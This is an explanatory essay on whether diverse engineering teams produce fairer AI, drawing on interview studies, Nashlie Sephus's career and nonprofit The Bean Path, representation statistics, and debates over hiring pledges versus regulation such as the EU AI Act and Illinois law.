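In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes say that little empirical work has examined how diversity affects fairness in AI development. In June and July 2024, they collected accounts from 25 professionals on four projects at a large software company operating in Brazil and Portugal.

One project was a system for translating sign language. A participant said that having a deaf person involved "completely changed the way we worked", and another said that a deaf colleague had led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the product. The colleague clearly affected the design, but a deaf colleague may also bring expertise in sign language, and a hearing interpreter might have given the team some of the same help.

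One participant said that the team had deliberately included people with reduced mobility or visible conditions, and that this had led to fairer training sets. Another described revising a dataset to add people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, and other skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent. The researchers do not say that anyone on that team had vitiligo, so the example does not show that the team's composition led to the improvement.

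A second paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of bias, alongside problems such as unbalanced data and improvised testing. It covers the same four projects as the first paper, and apparently uses the same interviews, so it is not independent support.

The interviews have other weaknesses. Twenty of the 25 participants were White and one was Black. No participant reported conflict or tension from diversity, although earlier research on software teams had found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not anonymous and may have given socially desirable answers. The researchers relied on participants' memories and beliefs about their own teams, and did not measure whether any model's subgroup error rates had fallen.

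## Hiring and training compared with regulation and structural change

Even if diverse teams build fairer models, underrepresented engineers have to get onto those teams first. Sephus wants employers to hire more widely, and on nights and weekends she runs The Bean Path, a nonprofit that teaches technology skills. Critics of this approach would first change the institutions that exclude people, or the law.

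### How Sephus got in

Sephus told CodeNewbie that when she was a girl, the word "engineer" made people think of railway workers. After eighth grade, a teacher sent her to an engineering camp for girls at Mississippi State University, where the mentors were women studying engineering. She later earned her first degree there. In her first coding class, everyone else already seemed to know how to code, and when classmates chose groups, often nobody picked her. She often went to her professors' office hours and finished among the top three students in her class.

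Sephus has also criticized large employers' preference for advanced degrees. A GEM Fellowship covered her own graduate tuition and came with paid internships, according to Innovation & Tech Today's *Dr. Nashlie Sephus Discusses Diversity in Tech*. To build Partpic's development team, she hired three African American friends from Georgia Tech, all of them GEM Fellows with graduate degrees in electrical and computer engineering. Their degrees presumably helped them get the jobs. At a company where most engineers are white or Asian men, hiring through friends would tend to bring in more of them.

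The same article, undated but apparently from 2019, calls her the only Black woman among more than 900 applied scientists at Amazon. It gives no source for the figure.

### Where the numbers fall

Demographic data on AI teams is hard to find. Even the data on AI education is so patchy that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) often uses computer science figures instead. For technology companies as a whole, Fortune's *The Black women making tech more equal* (2021) cites a 2020 San Jose State University study that found 3% of employees at the top 75 companies were Black. Fortune (2025) reported that the share at Google was 5.7% in the company's 2024 figures.

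The Black share has already fallen well before anyone applies for a job. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Students Earned Less than Five Percent of Physics Bachelor's Degrees Awarded* gives figures for first degrees, and the Computing Research Association surveys doctoral programmes in computing:

| Group in the United States | Black share |
|---|---|
| All bachelor's degrees, 2024–25 | 10.2% |
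| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 2024–25 | 7.5% |
| Domestic applications to computing doctoral programmes, 2025 | 5.2% |
| Domestic offers from those programmes, 2025 | 6.0% |
| Resident computer science doctoral students, 2025 | 5.0% |

The last three percentages exclude people whose race the universities did not report, including 44% of domestic applicants, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the Black share of offers is no lower than the Black share of applications. The shortfall seems to arise before students apply, and an employer that requires a doctorate will recruit from a pool that already has it.

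The numbers are much smaller for Black women. They earned 1.1% of all US engineering degrees in 2024, according to Women in Academia Report's *Women Earned One Quarter of All Engineering Degrees Awarded in 2024* (2026). The Computing Research Association counted 58 resident Black women among 13,910 computer science doctoral students of known residency and ethnicity. If Amazon had picked 900 applied scientists at random from that group, it could have expected about four resident Black women, with about a one-in-nine chance of getting one or none.

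The comparison is rough because the survey is several years newer than the Amazon figure and doesn't break down foreign students by race. But it suggests that Sephus was isolated at Amazon more because few Black women reach the hiring pool than because of how Amazon treated those who did.

### The Bean Path

The Bean Path began in 2018. Sephus and some friends advertised technology help at a local library, and within a few months people were lining up before the doors opened, according to Our Mississippi Home. Some wanted advice on building a website, and some were older adults learning to use their devices. Others were children who "just wanted to see what an engineer looked like", Sephus told ACM ByteCast.

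The group now has a makerspace, a workshop with shared tools, in a former parts warehouse downtown. Members can use laser cutters, 3D printers and sewing machines, and young people can take robotics classes and coding camps. Sephus told Visit Jackson's *Soul Sessions Podcast* that arts and crafts get people through the door, and she can then move them on to subjects like AI.

The Bean Path had helped over 350 people by October 2020, Sephus said in CMD-IT's *An Interview with Nashlie Sephus on Creating Change* (2020). By January 2023, it had helped more than 2,000 people and businesses. It now claims to have reached over 10,000 people, including more than 1,000 students at its camps and after-school courses. The Mississippi AI Collaborative, a statewide partnership to which it belongs, has taught roughly 6,500 people about AI, as Jatavian Walker reported in *Mississippi AI Collaborative Southern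 Spark Conference provides insight to professionals about AI*.

None of these figures shows how many people went on to an engineering degree or a job on an AI team, so they can't support the claim that this kind of training changes who builds AI. It would be unfair to expect many yet, because a 13-year-old who came to the library in 2018 is only about 21 now, and a retiree who wants help with a phone isn't looking for a tech job. The Bean Path has also given students and teachers $25,000 in total, which is too little to pay for many advanced degrees. The Jackson Advocate described a pilot more closely tied to employment, based at the makerspace, in which small businesses get help with AI while students gain experience and build portfolios.

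Sephus's two aims are also in tension. She wants more people like her on the teams that design AI, but she also wants to end Mississippi's "brain drain", in which talented people leave for better jobs and pay. If The Bean Path trained a hundred engineers and they all moved to Seattle, Amazon's teams would become more diverse, but Jackson would lose those engineers. She told Our Mississippi Home that people won't leave if there are jobs in Jackson. Remote work might serve both aims if employers allow it.

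### Whether people lack skills or are shut out

The following critics address the general argument for diversity, not Sephus by name. In *Beyond the Technology*, A. Nicki Washington, who teaches computer science at Duke University, objects that most efforts to diversify computing focus on the "assumed deficits" of underrepresented people. Washington puts much of the blame on harmful universities and workplaces. Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford made a similar case about the AI industry in *Discriminating Systems* (2019), arguing that decades of attention to the "pipeline" of qualified people had not dealt with problems such as harassment, unfair pay and tokenism, which make people leave or stay away.

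Sephus's career offers some support for this. After her doctorate she worked for a consulting firm in New York, where, she told ACM ByteCast, she was often the woman who wasn't heard in meetings. Within about a year she was running the technology at Partpic, a startup, and felt that there was "no glass ceiling". Her skills can't have changed much in that time. She added that no big corporation would have given her that opportunity, and she joined Amazon when it bought Partpic.

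Employers also overlook people who already have the skills, and a coding camp in Jackson won't change that. *Why companies committed to diversity in tech are still selecting from the…* (McGirt and Vanian, 2022) describes a Tufts University analysis of résumés and social media, which found that Atlanta has the largest pool of Black AI practitioners of any US city. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts, told McGirt and Vanian that recruiters avoid risk and worry that a manager will ask why they hired someone from Georgia Tech instead of Stanford.

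The best reply is that both problems exist. A welcoming workplace doesn't help someone who has never heard of computer engineering, as Sephus hadn't until that summer camp. Her view may also be close to Washington's. According to AiiCE's *Sephus receives BEYA 2024 Black Engineer Award*, she sits on the external advisory board of an alliance for identity-inclusive computing education, which is the approach Washington recommends.

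### Employees without the power to act

An engineer who notices a serious fault may be unable to stop the release. Mutale Nkonde, who runs the nonprofit AI for the People, told Fortune that "the institutions themselves need to change" and become workplaces that share power. Her organisation aims to increase the number of Black professionals at American technology companies, so she evidently sees hiring and structural change as compatible.

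A recent dispute at Amazon, though not about a model, illustrates how little diverse staff can do once somebody else has made a decision. Until late December 2024, the company's policy page supported legislation against racial bias in policing. Some employees were dismayed to notice that the page had changed, according to a *Washington Post* story republished by The Nightly as *Amazon cuts mentions of DEI and LGBTQ rights from public policies*. A spokesperson replied that Amazon updates the page from time to time.

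A supporter of diverse hiring could answer that this is a reason to promote people as well as hire them. Sephus's audit work at Amazon at least gave her a mandate to look for bias, which an ordinary engineer might not have, but a mandate to test is weaker than the power to block a release. A company could write down in advance the highest subgroup error rate it will accept and refuse to release any model that exceeds it. This structural remedy would protect a junior tester of any background who reports a problem.

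### Fairer systems and harmful uses

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum raised a deeper objection in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), arguing that efforts to fix bias distract people from asking whether a system should exist at all. Making face recognition work equally well on everyone also makes it more effective for surveillance.

A fairer system could lead to more mistakes. Suppose police run 1,000 searches a year on Black residents and 1% return a false match, for a total of ten. Engineers then cut the rate to 0.1%, the same as for white residents. If the police trust the system more as a result and run 20,000 searches, the number of false matches doubles to twenty. Correct matches would also multiply, and these could harm people too, such as those whom the police follow to a protest.

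This is the strongest objection to treating diversity as a remedy for the harms of AI in general. It matters less to the narrower claim about algorithmic bias, and it barely applies to many products. For example, a car radio that understands a Southern accent makes nobody worse off. A diverse team might also be quicker to question a harmful use, but its members would need the power to refuse the work.

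### Hiring pledges in place of rules

Companies may prefer diversity pledges to laws because they can set the terms themselves and drop the pledges later. In 2020, Amazon aimed to double its number of Black vice presidents and directors, and it set the same target the next year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Amazon joins other companies in scaling back DEI programs*.

Some diversity pledges have been followed by progress, though. Google set a goal in 2020 of increasing the representation of underrepresented groups among its leaders by 30%, and by 2024 the Black share of its leadership had risen from 2.6% to 5.1%, Fortune reported. Some of that increase might have happened without the goal. It is also unclear whether Amazon used hiring to fend off regulation. When it first suspended police use of Rekognition, it called for stronger government regulation of face recognition and said it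 hoped a one-year pause would give Congress time to act.

### What Sephus has said about regulation

Sephus also supports regulation. In 2019, when CodeNewbie asked whether companies, the government or some other institution would solve the problem of bias, she answered "all the above" and said that everyone must help find realistic solutions "that are enforceable". In 2024 she told ACM ByteCast that companies, consumers and government could work out how to regulate these technologies "like appliances". She wanted startups held accountable as well as large companies, since some startups will grow.

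Sephus did not explain the comparison. She probably meant that a product should have to pass a safety test regardless of who designed it, as a toaster does. But a toaster changes little after it leaves the factory, whereas in the same interview Sephus described "model drift", in which a system develops unwanted biases after release because its surroundings change. A rule for AI would therefore have to require repeated tests, and somebody would have to decide which groups to include in them.

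Sephus speaks as an Amazon employee. She told CMD-IT that she has testified before Congress for the company and that much of the work was educating politicians about AI. Amazon and Microsoft have also given money to The Bean Path. These ties make her silence on a particular law hard to interpret, though they don't make her support for regulation insincere. Amazon could afford compulsory testing more easily than a startup could.

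### Three remedies that do not depend on staffing

Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition limits what customers may do. It covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. The halt applies regardless of how accurate the system is, so it answers Powles and Nissenbaum directly. But Amazon imposed it and can lift it without anyone's permission, and it doesn't bind Amazon's competitors.

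For high-risk uses such as hiring, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine it for possible biases. The Act also lets them process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The data requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most live face recognition by police in public places.

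Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race. The law applies regardless of the employer's intentions or the makeup of the team that built the software. It covers only employment, so it would not help someone whose speech a car radio fails to recognize.

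These remedies would address the hair-length problem differently. Amazon's halt would block one use of the software but leave the fault in place. The EU's rules would require developers to look for biases, but developers might still not think of hair. Under the Illinois approach, an employer could be liable if the software rejected more Black women, whatever the cause, which would give the software's supplier a reason to investigate. In each case someone has to look for the fault, so regulation could make a diverse testing team more valuable.

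### The retreat from diversity programmes

In December 2024, after Donald Trump's election but before he returned to office, Amazon told employees in a memo that it had been "winding down outdated programs and materials" on diversity and aimed to finish by the end of the year, GeekWire reported. Amazon said it had reviewed hundreds of programmes and identified the ones it thought should continue, each aimed at a specific disparity and designed to end once the disparity was gone. Retail Dive pointed out that Amazon had not said it would abandon diversity work altogether. In February 2025 Amazon removed the only two references to diversity from its annual report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Drops DEI From Annual Report as Federal Scrutiny Looms* (2025).

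In January 2025, Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to pick large companies and other organisations for possible investigation over diversity programmes that amount to illegal discrimination. The order also put pressure on federal contractors such as Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government. Google dropped its leadership goal the next month and told staff it was considering further changes because of the order, Fortune (2025) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon ESG Investment Head Defends Mission, Stigmatized Title* (2026) described diversity programmes as having become a legal liability.

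Regulation has lost ground as well. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a practice hurts one group more than another without any proof of intent. Most algorithmic bias is of that kind. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and criticises a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had passed in 2024 and then postponed. *Report One* (2026), by the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force in Sephus's home state of Mississippi, has a section on the order. A company can drop a hiring goal on its own, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government has to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

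A serious weakness of relying on voluntary hiring is that companies can end their programmes by the time the students they encouraged graduate. Somebody who started college in 2020 because of that year's pledges would have graduated in 2024, just as Amazon was winding programmes down. A doctorate would have taken even longer. Legal pressure also extends to measures milder than quotas. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal funds against recruiting from particular places or universities chosen mainly for their racial makeup. A company that followed the advice to look in Atlanta, and said it was doing so to hire more Black engineers, might face the same objection. Dropping unnecessary degree requirements for every applicant would be legally safer, and would also address part of the problem Sephus described in 2019.
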